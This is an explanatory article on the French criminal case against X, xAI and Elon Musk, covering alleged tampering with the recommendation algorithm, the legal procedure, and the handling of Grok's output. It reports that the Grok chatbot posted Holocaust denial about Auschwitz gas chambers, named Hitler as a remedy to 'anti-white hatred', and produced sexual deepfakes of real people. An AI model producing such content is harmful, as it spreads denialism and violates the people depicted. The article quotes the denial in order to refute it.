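# The French criminal investigation of X over Grok's sexual deepfakes and the February 2026 search of its Paris offices

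## X, Grok and the stages of a French criminal case

The French criminal case against X, formerly Twitter, began in January 2025 as an inquiry into its recommendation algorithm, which selects and orders the posts each user sees. It now also covers Grok, a chatbot that answers users in public posts on X and can create and edit images. The Paris public prosecutor's office listed the suspected offences in a communiqué on 7 May 2026 (Parquet de Paris, 2026). They include complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images, distributing sexual deepfakes (sexual images, video or recordings of real people, made or altered with software without their consent), denying crimes against humanity, and several offences involving personal data and computer systems. The prosecutors are targeting X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings Corp, as well as Elon Musk, who controls these companies, and Linda Yaccarino,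 X's former chief executive. Investigating judges took over the case in May 2026, and the prosecutors have asked them to place all five under formal investigation. By early December 2026, no decision on that request had become public, and no court had tried or convicted anyone. X "categorically denies any wrongdoing", and Musk called the February 2026 search of its Paris offices a "political attack" (Hendrix, 2026).

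### The companies, their managers and the chatbot

X Corp runs the social network, and xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company, makes Grok. The two were separate businesses until March 2025, when xAI bought X in an exchange of shares and X.AI Holdings Corp became the parent of both. Quartz (2026) reported that xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes générés* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Wired report, puts SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026, the month of the search.

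The French prosecutors did not include SpaceX on their list, although they knew of the merger. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), they mentioned the merged company's stock market listing, planned for June 2026. They may have left SpaceX out because the Grok posts that brought the chatbot into the case date from before the merger. By contrast, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon named SpaceX alongside X Corp when they sued over Grok's sexual images in November 2026, according to Le Fil IA.

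The distinction between X Corp and xAI matters because of how Grok works on X. A user can tag Grok's account in a reply to somebody else's post and type a request, and Grok answers in the same thread with a post that other users can read. If the request is to alter a photograph in the original post, the altered picture can appear directly beneath the original. The user supplies the request, xAI's software makes the content, and X Corp's network publishes it, whereas on an ordinary social network users make the content and the company stores and displays it. This makes it harder to say whether X can claim the legal protection given to hosts, meaning services that store content supplied by their users. The prosecutors' communiqués do not divide the suspected offences among the companies, so it is not yet clear which company they hold responsible for which step.

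Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Yaccarino was chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025, according to Hendrix's chronology. Prosecutors summoned both as de facto and de jure managers of X "at the time of the events", according to their communiqué of 3 February (Parquet de Paris, 2026). A de jure manager formally holds the office, while a de facto manager runs the company in practice, whether or not they hold the office. Yaccarino left before Grok posted Holocaust denial in November 2025 and before the wave of sexual deepfakes around the new year, so the suspicions against her presumably rest on earlier events.

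### The prosecutors and the gendarmes

Laure Beccuau heads the Paris prosecutor's office. French prosecutors belong to the judiciary but work under the authority of the minister of justice, who can issue general policy instructions. Since 2013 the law has barred the minister from giving instructions in individual cases. On 23 November 2026, Beccuau told a parliamentary inquiry into violence around that autumn's demonstrations that the minister's circulars had not changed her office's policy, according to LCP's *17 octobre* (2026). The 2013 ban is relevant to X's accusation that the case is politically motivated, because it means the minister cannot lawfully order prosecutors to go after X.

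The office's cybercrime section, known as J3, opened the investigation. Johanna Brousse, a deputy prosecutor, joined the section in 2017 and has led it since September 2020, according to the French-American Foundation's *Johanna Brousse*. The section has concurrent national jurisdiction. Brousse told members of parliament in a June 2025 hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 11* (2025), that this lets it take serious cases from anywhere in France when they bear on national security and need a single, central investigation. Local prosecutors keep the rest. The section has a small team of five magistrates, two technical assistants, a legal officer who helps with international cooperation, and clerks.

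The same section is investigating the messaging service Telegram, whose founder, Pavel Durov, French police arrested in August 2024. Uren (2026), writing in Lawfare, sees a common strategy of putting pressure directly on technology executives. A comment Brousse made at the 2025 hearing fits that reading. She argued that an arrest warrant is worth having even when suspects live in countries that refuse extradition, because they can no longer travel freely, and that the threat is powerful even without a conviction. She was talking about hackers, but a warrant would restrict a company director's travel in much the same way.

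Paris prosecutors gave the case to the gendarmerie, a military force with police duties, on 9 July 2025 (Parquet de Paris, 2025). Its national cyber unit, UNCyber, investigates serious online crime and is separate from the national police's cybercrime office. UNCyber took part in the search of X's Paris offices in February 2026.

### From a report to a judgment

A French criminal case often starts with a report to the prosecutor. Anyone can make one, and article 40 of the Code of Criminal Procedure obliges public officials to report offences they learn of in their work. In this case, the cybercrime section received two reports on 12 January 2025, one from a member of parliament and one from a senior official at a public institution. The prosecutor decides whether to investigate. Suspects have nothing to contest at this stage and may not know that a report exists. If the prosecutor does not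 act on a victim's complaint, the victim can usually take it to an investigating judge and become a civil party, who joins the criminal case and can claim damages.

If the prosecutor goes ahead, a preliminary investigation follows. The prosecutor directs it, and police or gendarmes carry it out. The defence can do little at this stage. Suspects have no general right to see the file, and normally cannot ask the prosecutor for access until a year after a search or an interview. X was at this stage in July 2025 when it complained, in a statement that Hendrix summarised, that the investigation undermined its right to due process.

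A search during the preliminary investigation needs either the occupant's written consent or, for offences that carry at least three years in prison, authorisation from a liberty and custody judge. That judge rules on intrusive measures but does not run the investigation. An occupant who has not been prosecuted six months after the search can ask a liberty and custody judge to annul it. Once investigating judges have the case, the parties take such challenges to the investigating chamber of the court of appeal instead. If the chamber annuls a search, the evidence from it is removed from the file.

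Investigators may also summon a suspect to a voluntary interview (*audition libre*). The suspect is not in custody, may leave at any time, may stay silent and, where the offence carries a prison sentence, may bring a lawyer. The word "voluntary" is a little misleading, because article 78 of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires people to answer a summons. The prosecutor can authorise police to fetch those who do not, although French police have no such power in Texas. Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that when Musk and Yaccarino stayed away from their interviews on 20 April 2026, the prosecutors noted their absence and said it did not prevent the investigation from continuing.

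When the preliminary investigation has gone far enough, the prosecutor can drop the case, send it straight to trial or, as happened here, ask for a judicial investigation (*information judiciaire*). Independent investigating judges then take over from the prosecutor and must look for evidence in the suspect's favour as well as against. The prosecutor's request sets out the facts that the judges may examine. They can pursue anyone they find to be involved in those facts, but need a further request from the prosecutor to investigate new facts. If they refuse something the prosecutor asks for, the prosecutor can appeal.

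The Paris prosecutors next want the judges to place suspects under formal investigation (*mise en examen*). Article 80-1 of the Code of Criminal Procedure allows this only when serious or consistent evidence makes it likely that a person took part in an offence, as perpetrator or accomplice. The judges must first give the suspect a chance to be heard. If they find the evidence too weak, they can instead make the suspect an assisted witness, which is a lesser status. If the suspect doesn't appear, they can issue a warrant, which Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) described as equivalent to formal investigation. English-language reports often refer to formal investigation as "charges", which makes it sound closer to a trial than it is.

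Formal investigation has some advantages for a suspect, because it gives the defence lawyers access to the case file. They can ask the judges to question a witness or appoint an expert. They can also ask the investigating chamber to annul steps that broke the rules, including the decision to place their client under formal investigation.

When the investigation ends, the prosecutor gives an opinion and the judges either dismiss the case (*non-lieu*) or send it to trial. Civil parties can appeal against a dismissal. A defendant generally cannot appeal against being sent to trial for offences of this level, and must contest the case in the criminal court (*tribunal correctionnel*). That court can try a defendant who does not turn up. A convicted defendant can appeal, and then take points of law to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases.

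### Complicity, company liability and the organised group

Several of the suspected offences depend on general rules in the Penal Code that apply to any crime. Bossan's *La pluralité des modes de participation* reproduces the rules on complicity, articles 121-6 and 121-7, for law students. An accomplice is someone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit an offence. The term also covers anyone who provokes an offence by a gift, promise, threat, order or abuse of authority, or who gives instructions for committing it. The law punishes accomplices as if they had committed the offence themselves.

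Complicity therefore requires an offence by somebody else, some help or instigation, and knowledge. The courts ordinarily look for a positive act, and failing to stop an offence is rarely enough. Knowledge is likely to be the hardest element to prove with a network of X's size, because knowing that some users post child abuse images is not the same as knowingly helping them. In the prosecutors' May list, complicity applies only to the child abuse images, although press summaries have sometimes applied the word to the whole case. The prosecutors list the distribution of sexual deepfakes as an offence in its own right.

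Under article 121-2 of the French Penal Code, a company is criminally liable only for offences that its organs (such as a board of directors or chief executive) or representatives commit on its behalf. The government explained the limits of this rule in an answer to the Assemblée nationale when the present Code was new. An ordinary employee with no authority to represent a company cannot make it criminally liable. But de facto managers can count as representatives, because otherwise a company could escape liability by appointing figureheads.

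The Cour de cassation first required proof that an organ or representative of the company had committed the offence, then for a time allowed courts to presume this, according to the law firm Soulier Avocats. Judges must now explicitly identify the organ or representative. A scholarly defence of the strict view in Dalloz Étudiant argues that a company has no body or mind, so a court must first establish that its managers committed the offence.

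The prosecutors' description of Musk as a de facto manager therefore matters legally. To convict X Corp of complicity in distributing child abuse images, a court would have to find that a user distributed them, that an identifiable manager or representative knowingly helped, and that this person acted on the company's behalf. If that person is Musk, the company could still be convicted even though he is not its chief executive. Article 121-2 also lets a court convict both the company and the individual for the same facts, so prosecutors can target companies and managers together.

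Acting as an organised group (*bande organisée*) is an aggravating circumstance. Article 132-71 defines such a group as any group or agreement formed to prepare one or more offences, where material acts show the preparation. This circumstance raises the maximum sentence for offences whose definitions provide for it, and can give investigators wider powers. The prosecutors have attached it to the distribution of child abuse images, the fraudulent extraction of data, tampering with a data-processing system and running a platform for illicit transactions. They have not attached it to sexual deepfakes or denial of crimes against humanity.

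In a 2015 judgment, the Cour de cassation held that an organised group requires premeditation and a structured organisation among its members. A company has structure, but premeditation is harder to prove because it means showing that people planned the offences. A badly supervised product can do a great deal of harm without anyone planning an offence.

X Corp and xAI are American companies, but under article 113-2 of the Penal Code, French criminal law applies to a foreign company when at least one of the acts that make up the offence took place in France. Under article 113-2-1, an offence committed over an electronic network also counts as committed in France if the victim lives there or is a company with its seat there.

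## January to July 2025: the investigation of X's recommendation algorithm

### The two reports of 12 January

Éric Bothorel, an MP from President Emmanuel Macron's centrist party who has worked on cybersecurity, wrote to the Paris cybercrime section in January 2025. He was worried about recent changes to X's recommendation algorithm and Musk's apparent interference in running the network since 2022. According to Channels TV's *France Probes X Over Claims Algorithm Enabled 'Foreign Interference'*, an AFP story, he complained of a "reduction in the diversity of voices and options", unclear criteria for changing the algorithm and moderating posts, and Musk's "personal interventions". He called all this a threat to democracy.

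The other report reached the section on the same day, 12 January. The investigative weekly Le Canard enchaîné revealed in February that it came from a cybersecurity director in the public administration. The official wrote that X had made a "major modification" to its algorithm and now offered users a huge amount of hateful, racist and homophobic political content meant to skew democratic debate in France.

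The passages that AFP quoted from the two reports contain no measurements and no details of who at X changed the algorithm or when. A report to a prosecutor only has to give grounds for checking, but these gaps meant that the evidence had to come from elsewhere.

In a Euractiv article republished by the Kyiv Post, Bothorel said he chose a criminal complaint because he feared that Musk was influencing politics, especially in Germany, where Musk was backing the far-right AfD before the February election. He also said he was acting "in light of the silence from European authorities". The European Commission had been investigating X since December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that sets the duties of online platforms, but had not reached a final decision. In the same month as Bothorel's complaint, Aurore Lalucq, a French member of the European Parliament, complained about X's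 algorithm to Arcom, which applies the Digital Services Act in France. Arcom passed the matter on to Ireland, where X has its European headquarters, whereas French prosecutors could act on a criminal report themselves.

Laurent Buanec, X's director for France, said on 22 January that X had strict, public rules against hateful speech. He added that the company had built its algorithm to avoid offering such content to users.

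The prosecutors confirmed the case to the broadcaster Franceinfo on 7 February, three days before an international AI summit opened in Paris. They were already treating it as computer crime. Teiss' *Paris prosecutors probing Musk's X over alleged algorithmic distortions* quotes their statement that biased algorithms were "likely to have distorted the operation of an automated data processing system". The section's magistrates and technical assistants had begun to check Bothorel's claims.

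### The evidence behind the July decision

On 9 July the prosecutors handed the investigation to the gendarmerie, and two days later they announced it. In its communiqué, the Parquet de Paris (2025) said it had relied on checks, contributions from French researchers and material from various public institutions. It named no researchers or studies and gave no figures. AFP's English story had "political institutions" where the French text has "public" ones, an error that made the case sound more partisan.

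The public institutions may include Arcom and Viginum, the state agency that detects foreign manipulation campaigns online. In November, when it announced an investigation of TikTok, the Parquet de Paris (2025) said it works closely with both. As for the researchers, X named two people who it said would examine its data, but the prosecutors have not confirmed that either contributed to the July decision.

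It is therefore impossible to judge the research the prosecutors used, but other published measurements of X's feed give some idea of what outside research can show. Timothy Graham of QUT, an Australian university, cites a 2022 study, from before Musk bought the company, which found that Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of the seven countries covered. If the feed already leaned right then, a rightward lean in 2025 does not prove that Musk's company tampered with it.

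Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* describes an experiment by Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues that went further. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023, according to La Grande Conversation's *Sarah Knafo et Elon Musk* (2026). The ranked feed led people to follow more right-leaning accounts, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the ranking itself had an effect. But the participants were American, and the paper appeared in *Nature* only in 2026, well after the prosecutors' decision.

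The French figures are also later, and harder to interpret. La Grande Conversation compared two politicians with similar numbers of followers on X, Sarah Knafo of the far right and Rachida Dati of the conservative Les Républicains. In January 2026, Knafo's campaign videos drew nearly 17 million views and Dati's drew 1.4 million. Knafo had posted 54 videos and Dati 12, so the gap per video was much smaller but still large, at a little over 300,000 views against about 117,000. The algorithm could explain this gap, but so could a more right-wing audience on X, or Knafo's supporters sharing her videos more.

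In March 2026 the campaign group People vs Big Tech tested X with new French accounts. Of the five accounts that X showed most often, excluding politicians and parties, four promoted the far right. The group found a comparable trend on TikTok, which Musk does not own. Software that simply favours whatever holds people's attention might produce a similar pattern on both networks.

All these studies measure the ranking system's output. To prove the suspected offence, prosecutors also need to show that somebody changed the system, and probably why. X holds that evidence in old versions of the software, records of who approved each change, and messages between managers and engineers.

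### The two computer offences

In July the prosecutors named two suspected offences, both committed as an organised group: "alteration" of the operation of an automated data processing system, and fraudulent extraction of data from one. The French term, *système de traitement automatisé de données*, covers almost any computer system that stores or handles data. The communiqué does not give article numbers, but the descriptions match two neighbouring provisions of the Penal Code.

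Article 323-2 makes it an offence to hinder the operation of a data processing system or to distort it (*fausser*). Article 323-3 covers anyone who fraudulently puts data into a system, or fraudulently extracts, keeps, copies, transmits, deletes or modifies the data in it. Each offence carries up to five years in prison and a €150,000 fine. If an organised group commits it, article 323-4-1 raises the maximum to ten years and €300,000. A company can be fined five times as much as an individual, so X Corp would risk up to €1.5 million for each offence. AFP reported that X could face a fine in the billions under the Digital Services Act, so the main risk in the criminal case is to individuals, who could go to prison.

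By February 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office was using "falsification", which is closer to the verb in article 323-2, instead of "alteration". The list sent to the investigating judges in May still included both offences.

Parliament designed this chapter of the Code with hackers in mind. Its first article, 323-1, covers fraudulently entering a system or staying in it. According to a course at Université Paris-Saclay, "fraudulently" means that the offender knows they have no authorisation. The articles that follow cover what an intruder might do next, such as crashing the system or copying its files.

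The cybercrime section's powers may help explain how a complaint about political bias became a case about tampering with computers. The section has national jurisdiction over attacks on data processing systems and computer sabotage, as the Ministère de la Justice's *L'appréhension judiciaire de la lutte contre les manipulations de l'information* (2026) sets out for prosecutors. French law has no general offence of running a biased social network, so a prosecutor in this section who took Bothorel's complaint seriously would naturally look at the computer offences first.

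### Can an owner tamper with its own system?

The prosecutors have not published their legal reasoning. The articles and the case law would allow an argument along these lines:

1. X's servers and ranking software together form an automated data processing system. X would struggle to dispute this.
2. Somebody at X changed how the system ranks posts, for example by giving more weight to certain accounts or opinions. This is a question of fact, and the public evidence does not settle it.
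3. The change distorted the system's operation. For this the prosecutors need a standard of normal operation, and the best candidate is X's own description of its feed. The Digital Services Act obliges platforms to state the main parameters of their recommendations in their terms and conditions. If X told users that it ranked posts by their interests while secretly favouring its owner's politics, the system would no longer be doing what X said it did.
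4. The people responsible acted deliberately. Article 323-2 does not contain the word "fraudulently", unlike the articles on either side of it, so the prosecutors could argue that they need not prove a lack of authorisation.
5. An identifiable manager or representative of X took part on the company's behalf and, for the organised group, the people involved had planned the change together.

French courts have applied these articles to people who did not break into anything. The Cour de cassation (1996) held that a supplier commits an offence under them by deliberately putting a virus into a client's software, or by failing to warn the client after learning that a virus got in by accident. In a case about deleted accounting entries that reached the Cour de cassation (1999), the judges reasoned that a deletion can be fraudulent without any wish to cause harm, because it is enough that the operation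 is forbidden. Accounting rules forbid deleting a validated entry. By analogy, X's ownership of its software might not protect it if another law prohibited the change.

A more recent decision strongly supports X. The French tax authorities had complained about accounting software that let pharmacists use a password to delete certain cash sales before the accounts were closed. Prosecutors suspected the companies behind it of supplying a tool for committing computer offences. The Cour de cassation (2020) upheld the decision to drop the case. It held that articles 323-1 to 323-3 do not apply to people who are entitled to access and modify data and who delete some of it, as long as they do not hide the deletion from other users of the system.

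X runs its own ranking system, much as the pharmacists owned their data. If hiding sales from the tax authorities does not count as an attack on a data system, it is hard to see why adjusting a news feed should. The prosecutors' best answer is probably the condition about other users. The tax authorities did not use the pharmacy software, whereas X has many users and may have hidden the change from them. But the court may only have meant people who work with the same data, such as a pharmacist's colleagues. The decision also concerned deleted data, not a distorted ranking, although the court worded it to cover article 323-2 as well.

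A broader objection is that ranking is an editorial choice. Unless a feed is purely chronological, somebody has to decide whether the software should favour recent posts, popular ones or posts from friends, and no setting is neutral. On this view, changing the ranking is no more tampering with the system than moving political stories to the front page is tampering with a printing press. The Digital Services Act also treats ranking as lawful and regulates it, mainly by requiring transparency and risk assessments. French courts must interpret criminal law strictly, which should make them wary of stretching a hacking offence to cover ranking. X can also argue that the ranked feed is optional. According to the Assemblée nationale record, its representatives told a parliamentary inquiry in 2025 that users can choose to see posts from the accounts they follow in reverse chronological order.

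This defence has a drawback for X, since a company that claims editorial control over its feed looks less like a mere host. It is also much stronger for a choice made openly than for a secret one. Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire relative à la mobilisation de l'autorité judiciaire* (2026) draws a similar line, distinguishing manipulation of information from free expression as deliberate, clandestine, hostile, and intended to act on public opinion or harm the nation's fundamental interests. It adds that manipulation, which involves spreading false, misleading or distorted information, is not necessarily a crime. Promoting sincere but extreme posts does not obviously fit that description. The tampering charge therefore looks weak unless investigators find that X concealed what it was doing.

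The extraction offence is even harder to assess. Parliament added "extracting" to article 323-3 in 2014 because theft law was a poor fit for copying data, which leaves the original in place. The July communiqué does not specify who took which data, or from where. In *France is investigating X over algorithm enabling 'foreign interference'* (2025), Semafor took the suspicion to be that X had illegally harvested its users' data. But X plainly has access to the data on its own servers, so the 2020 decision is an obstacle here too. Data protection offences would fit a misuse of users' data better, and the prosecutors had added two of them by May 2026.

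Both reports had alleged foreign interference, but the suspected offences did not include it. A 2024 law made it an aggravating circumstance for offences committed to serve a foreign power, company or organisation. AFP reported in July 2025 that the prosecutors were not applying this aggravating circumstance but might later. It does not appear on their May 2026 list either.

### X's refusal to hand over its algorithm

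The decision of 9 July allowed investigators to carry out searches, wiretaps and surveillance against Musk and X's executives, or summon them for questioning, according to ThePrint's *X says it won't cooperate with 'politically motivated' French probe*, a Reuters story. On 19 July the prosecutors sent X a formal request for its recommendation algorithm. X replied two days later in a post on its Global Government Affairs account. It denied manipulating the algorithm or extracting data fraudulently, called Bothorel's accusation of foreign interference "completely false", and said it had refused the French demands, "as we have a legal right to do". Reuters reported that refusing such a request can lead to anything from a fine to a charge of obstructing justice.

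X and the prosecutors disagreed about what the request covered. X said that the authorities wanted the algorithm and "real-time data about all user posts". The prosecutors said they had asked only for the algorithm and had offered a secure channel to give investigators confidential access. They told Reuters, in a story carried by FBC News (*Paris prosecutors*, 2025), that they were not seeking private data and that X had yet to reply to them officially. Neither side has published the request, so it is unclear who described it correctly. The difference affects X's argument that it was protecting its users' privacy, because ranking software can be examined without reading everybody's posts as they appear, though investigators would need some data to see how it behaves in practice.

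X also complained that it had not been told the specific allegations, though suspects usually aren't at this stage of a French case. It objected in particular to the organised-group label, which it said is "usually reserved for drug cartels or mafia groups" and lets police tap employees' personal devices, as Courthouse News' *Musk's X calls French foreign interference probe 'politically motivated'* reported. The label does give police that power, which is a serious matter for staff whom nobody has accused of anything. But X exaggerated when it compared the label's use to cartel cases, because the Penal Code provides specifically for computer offences by organised groups. The prosecutors have not said what planning they suspect.

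### The dispute over the experts

X said that David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi were going to analyse its data. Chavalarias is a mathematician who directs the Paris Complex Systems Institute, and Panahi leads the institute's AI platform. In a post quoted by McNamee in *X refuses to hand over data for 'politically motivated' French probe*, X accused Chavalarias of running a campaign to make people leave the platform. It said that Panahi had worked with him on research showing "open hostility towards X", and that their involvement meant a "predetermined outcome".

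The campaign, HelloQuitteX, helped users move their contacts from X to other networks, and it was controversial in France before X mentioned it. In a question about HelloQuitteX in January 2025, a member of parliament asked the government to end "propaganda" in public research. The far-right Rassemblement National and its allies applauded the question, according to the Assemblée nationale record. Chavalarias has also set out his views in *Toxic Data*, a book that grew out of a project tracking political activity on Twitter. Schuh reviewed the book in *Les réseaux sociaux, incompatibles avec la démocratie ?* and summarized its conclusion as being that networks such as X and Facebook endanger democracy.

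Panahi denied any part in the investigation. He told Reuters that X had named him by mistake because of his earlier projects with Chavalarias, and that none of those projects had any hostile intent towards X. He added that he would sue for defamation if he received hate speech as a result. X stood by its statement. Chavalarias did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

X's objection to Chavalarias was reasonable, if the prosecutors intended to use him. He knows the subject well, but he campaigns for people to leave X, which makes him a poor choice to judge it, and any court would have to ask how far it could rely on his findings. The objection to Panahi is much weaker, because it rests on work he did with a colleague. X did not hand over the data, so the dispute was about an analysis that had not taken place. The case is now before investigating judges, who can choose other experts.

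More broadly, X claimed that the investigation was "distorting French law in order to serve a political agenda" and restrict free speech. Bothorel belongs to the president's party, which X could cite as support. In response, Bothorel defended the independence of French judges and prosecutors, a concept he said "seems completely upended in the United States at the moment". He also argued that a lack of oversight endangers freedom as much as censorship does.

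The TikTok case counts against the idea that the cybercrime section singled out X because of Musk's politics. It also began with a member of parliament's complaint about an algorithm, but that complaint came from Arthur Delaporte, a Socialist who was concerned that TikTok could push vulnerable young people towards suicide. But Johanna Brousse, who runs the section, later called for Musk's formal investigation in a book due out in September 2026, according to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026). Her position was already known because her office had made that request in May, but arguing for it in a book while the judges were still considering it makes her easier to portray as a campaigner.

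### The first American reaction

The US State Department sided with X on 25 July, when its Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights and Labor posted on the platform that "an activist French prosecutor" was requesting information on X's proprietary algorithm and had classified X as an "organized crime group". Firstpost's *US slams France's criminal investigation into Elon Musk's X* (2025), an AFP story, also quotes the bureau's promise to defend the free speech of all Americans against "acts of foreign censorship".

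The prosecutors had attached an aggravating circumstance to two suspected offences, but they had not classified X as a criminal organisation. The bureau was also vague about what censorship it meant, since the prosecutors had asked to examine the algorithm and had not asked X to remove any posts. Its concern makes more sense as a fear that a company facing prosecution over its ranking might show fewer posts of the kind that French officials dislike.

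Officials in President Donald Trump's administration had for months been accusing European governments of censoring right-wing views, and the French case fitted that complaint. Musk and Trump had fallen out by then, so the statement was probably not a personal favour to Musk. The support was only verbal in July 2025, but in April 2026 the US Department of Justice refused to assist the French investigation, according to a post by Telegram founder Pavel Durov quoted by Brussels Signal (2026).

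## November 2025: Grok's posts denying the Holocaust

### What Grok wrote

On 17 November 2025, Grok told an X user in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". The SS used Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide, to murder prisoners there. Grok also claimed that the ventilation suited disinfection, not mass executions. According to the French text in LDH and SOS Racisme's *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), it described the cyanide residues as tiny and consistent with decontamination but not with repeated killings.

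Grok presented the cyanide argument, which Holocaust deniers have used for decades, as if it were a forensic finding. The argument fails because insects survive far higher concentrations of the gas than people do. Delousing rooms therefore needed more gas for longer, and their walls absorbed more of it.

The post was still up at 18:00 GMT on Wednesday, with a million views, according to *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*, an AFP story in The Times of Israel. By then or soon afterwards, the Auschwitz Memorial had drawn attention to the exchange on X, saying that the reply distorted history and broke the platform's rules.

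Grok's account later posted that the reply was wrong and had been deleted, and pointed to evidence of the murders. When the Associated Press asked Grok about Auschwitz on Friday, its answers appeared accurate. But X published no clarification of its own, and neither X nor xAI immediately responded to the agency's request for comment, according to the AP story in Newsday. Grok's correction came from the same software as the error, so it is not a company statement and is poor evidence of what went wrong.

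### The complaints

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights association, and the anti-racism group SOS Racisme announced a joint criminal complaint on 20 November. They were also reporting the post to Pharos, the police platform for illegal online content, and to the regulator Arcom. Several ministers, including industry minister Roland Lescure, reported the post to the prosecutors, as public officials must. The ministers called the content "manifestly illicit" and suggested it could amount to racially motivated defamation as well as denial of crimes against humanity. The prosecutors' later lists of suspected offences do not include defamation.

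The prosecutors had already told AFP on Wednesday 19 November that Grok's comments were now part of the cybercrime section's existing investigation, and that it would analyse how the AI worked. The case, which had concerned how X ranked posts, now also covered what xAI's software wrote.

LDH and SOS Racisme argued that Grok's Holocaust denial was predictable, because X's algorithms favoured hateful content and conspiracy theories and the network lacked moderation. There could be a link, since Grok can draw on posts from X when it answers, but the two groups offered no evidence that such posts caused the reply. Both groups also openly oppose the company. LDH's *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (2026) called X a far-right platform and urged politicians and the media to leave it. Their opposition matters less than that of the disputed expert David Chavalarias, because the complaint rests on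 a public post that anyone could read.

### The offence of contesting crimes against humanity

The offence is in article 24 bis of the press law of 29 July 1881. Parliament added it in 1990 through the Gayssot Act. When debate opened that May, the bill's rapporteur, François Asensi, cited 18 antisemitic acts and 149 threats recorded the previous year, according to the Assemblée nationale.

The first paragraph of the article applies to anyone who publicly contests the existence of crimes against humanity as defined in the Nuremberg tribunal's statute. The crimes must have been committed by members of an organisation the tribunal declared criminal, such as the SS, or by someone a French or international court has convicted of them. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. A second paragraph covers other genocides, crimes against humanity and war crimes, with further conditions.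 A 2017 law extended that paragraph to crimes of enslavement, according to CNCDH's *Panorama de la législation existante* (2023).

Grok's words fit the first paragraph easily. A person does not have to deny the whole Holocaust to commit the offence. In 1991 a Paris court convicted Robert Faurisson for calling the gas chambers a myth in a magazine interview, and it also convicted the magazine's editor. Grok's claim that the gas chambers were for disinfection is much the same as Faurisson's.

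The statement must also be public. According to the Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur un projet de loi de cohésion républicaine* (2026), the Cour de cassation held in 2013 that insults on a social media account open only to a very small group of approved contacts were not public. A reply that a million people have viewed is plainly public. Article 24 bis would probably not apply if Grok had given the same answer in a private chat.

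A free speech defence would be difficult in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights has allowed states to punish serious hate speech, and in 2003 it rejected a complaint by Roger Garaudy, a French writer convicted of Holocaust denial under this article. The Conseil d'Etat, which advises the government on bills, noted that the court also protects ideas that offend or shock, and even challenges to historical truths.

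Prosecutors have one year from publication to act on this offence, compared with three months for most press offences. They requested a judicial investigation on 6 May 2026, within that limit.

### Who is responsible for a chatbot's words?

Article 24 bis punishes people who contest crimes, and Grok is not a person. French press law normally finds the responsible person through a "cascade", an order of priority that starts with whoever controls publication. For online services, the rules are in article 93-3 of a 1982 law on audiovisual communication:

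1. The director of publication is liable as the main offender if the message was fixed before it reached the public. When a company provides the service, this director is its legal representative.
2. Otherwise, the author is liable.
3. If there is no author to prosecute, the producer of the service is liable.

Prosecutors probably have the best chance if they treat Grok's posts as xAI's own publication and Musk, who heads xAI, as the publication's director. No one outside xAI wrote the posts, and the company chose to let Grok post without a human checking each reply.

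The 1982 law does not settle whether Grok's replies count as "fixed" before they are posted. The rule makes sense for broadcasting, where a director can check a recorded programme but not what a guest says live. Grok's software composes each reply before posting it, so the text is literally fixed first. But this happens within seconds, and X could argue that a message is fixed only if somebody has a real chance to stop it. Prosecutors could reply that xAI had that chance when it designed the system, and could have added a filter or a delay.

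If the director cannot be held liable, the obvious candidates for author are the user and the people who built Grok. The user supplied a prompt, but asking about gas chambers is not denying that they existed. A user who deliberately coaxed Grok into denial would be easier to blame. The engineers wrote the software and instructions, but probably never saw the sentences about Auschwitz before Grok posted them.

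The remaining category is the producer, which the Cour de cassation has applied to people who set up online forums. In 2011 the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, ruled that a producer cannot be convicted solely for a user's message that they did not know about before it went online. Grok is not an ordinary user, so this protection does not clearly cover its posts, but Musk's lawyers could argue that the same principle should protect someone who did not know what a machine was about to write.

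### Can prosecutors show intent?

Article 121-3 of the Penal Code requires intent for an offence of this level unless the law makes carelessness enough, which article 24 bis does not. A chatbot has no intent that a court could attribute to its owner, so the prosecutors need a human being who meant to publish the denial, or whom the law treats as having done so.

French courts hold directors of publication responsible because it is their job to check what they publish, and not having read an article is no defence. If Musk counts as the director of publication, prosecutors may not need to prove that he knew about Grok's post. Otherwise, they would need evidence connecting him or somebody else to the Holocaust denial.

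No such evidence is public. Important evidence would include instructions telling Grok to question established accounts of the Holocaust, or internal warnings that it was denying the Holocaust and a decision not to act on them. Prosecutors presumably hoped to learn whether such evidence existed by examining how the AI worked. Grok gave the Associated Press accurate answers on Friday, which fits an erratic system better than a standing instruction to deny the Holocaust, although xAI could have changed Grok in the meantime.

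In July 2025, a user asked Grok which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with "anti-white hatred", and it answered "Adolf Hitler", according to LDH and SOS Racisme. Musk's company removed posts of that kind after complaints. It therefore had reason to expect trouble before the November post, but this does not show that it intended Grok to deny the Holocaust.

The post stayed online for two days, which could also affect a possible defence under Article 93-3. The article protects a director from liability for a user's contribution if the director did not know about it beforehand or removed it promptly on learning of it. Even if X could apply this rule to Grok's posts, it would have to show when its staff learned of this one. A slow removal would weaken the defence, but would not by itself prove that anybody intended to publish the post.

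### The exclusion of companies and the 2026 bill

According to Newsday, the complaint by LDH and SOS Racisme accuses Grok and X of contesting crimes against humanity. Under current law, a French court cannot convict either of them of that offence. Article 43-1 of the 1881 law exempts companies from the general rule on company liability, article 121-2 of the Penal Code, for press offences covered by the cascade. Article 93-4 of the 1982 law does the same for audiovisual and online communication.

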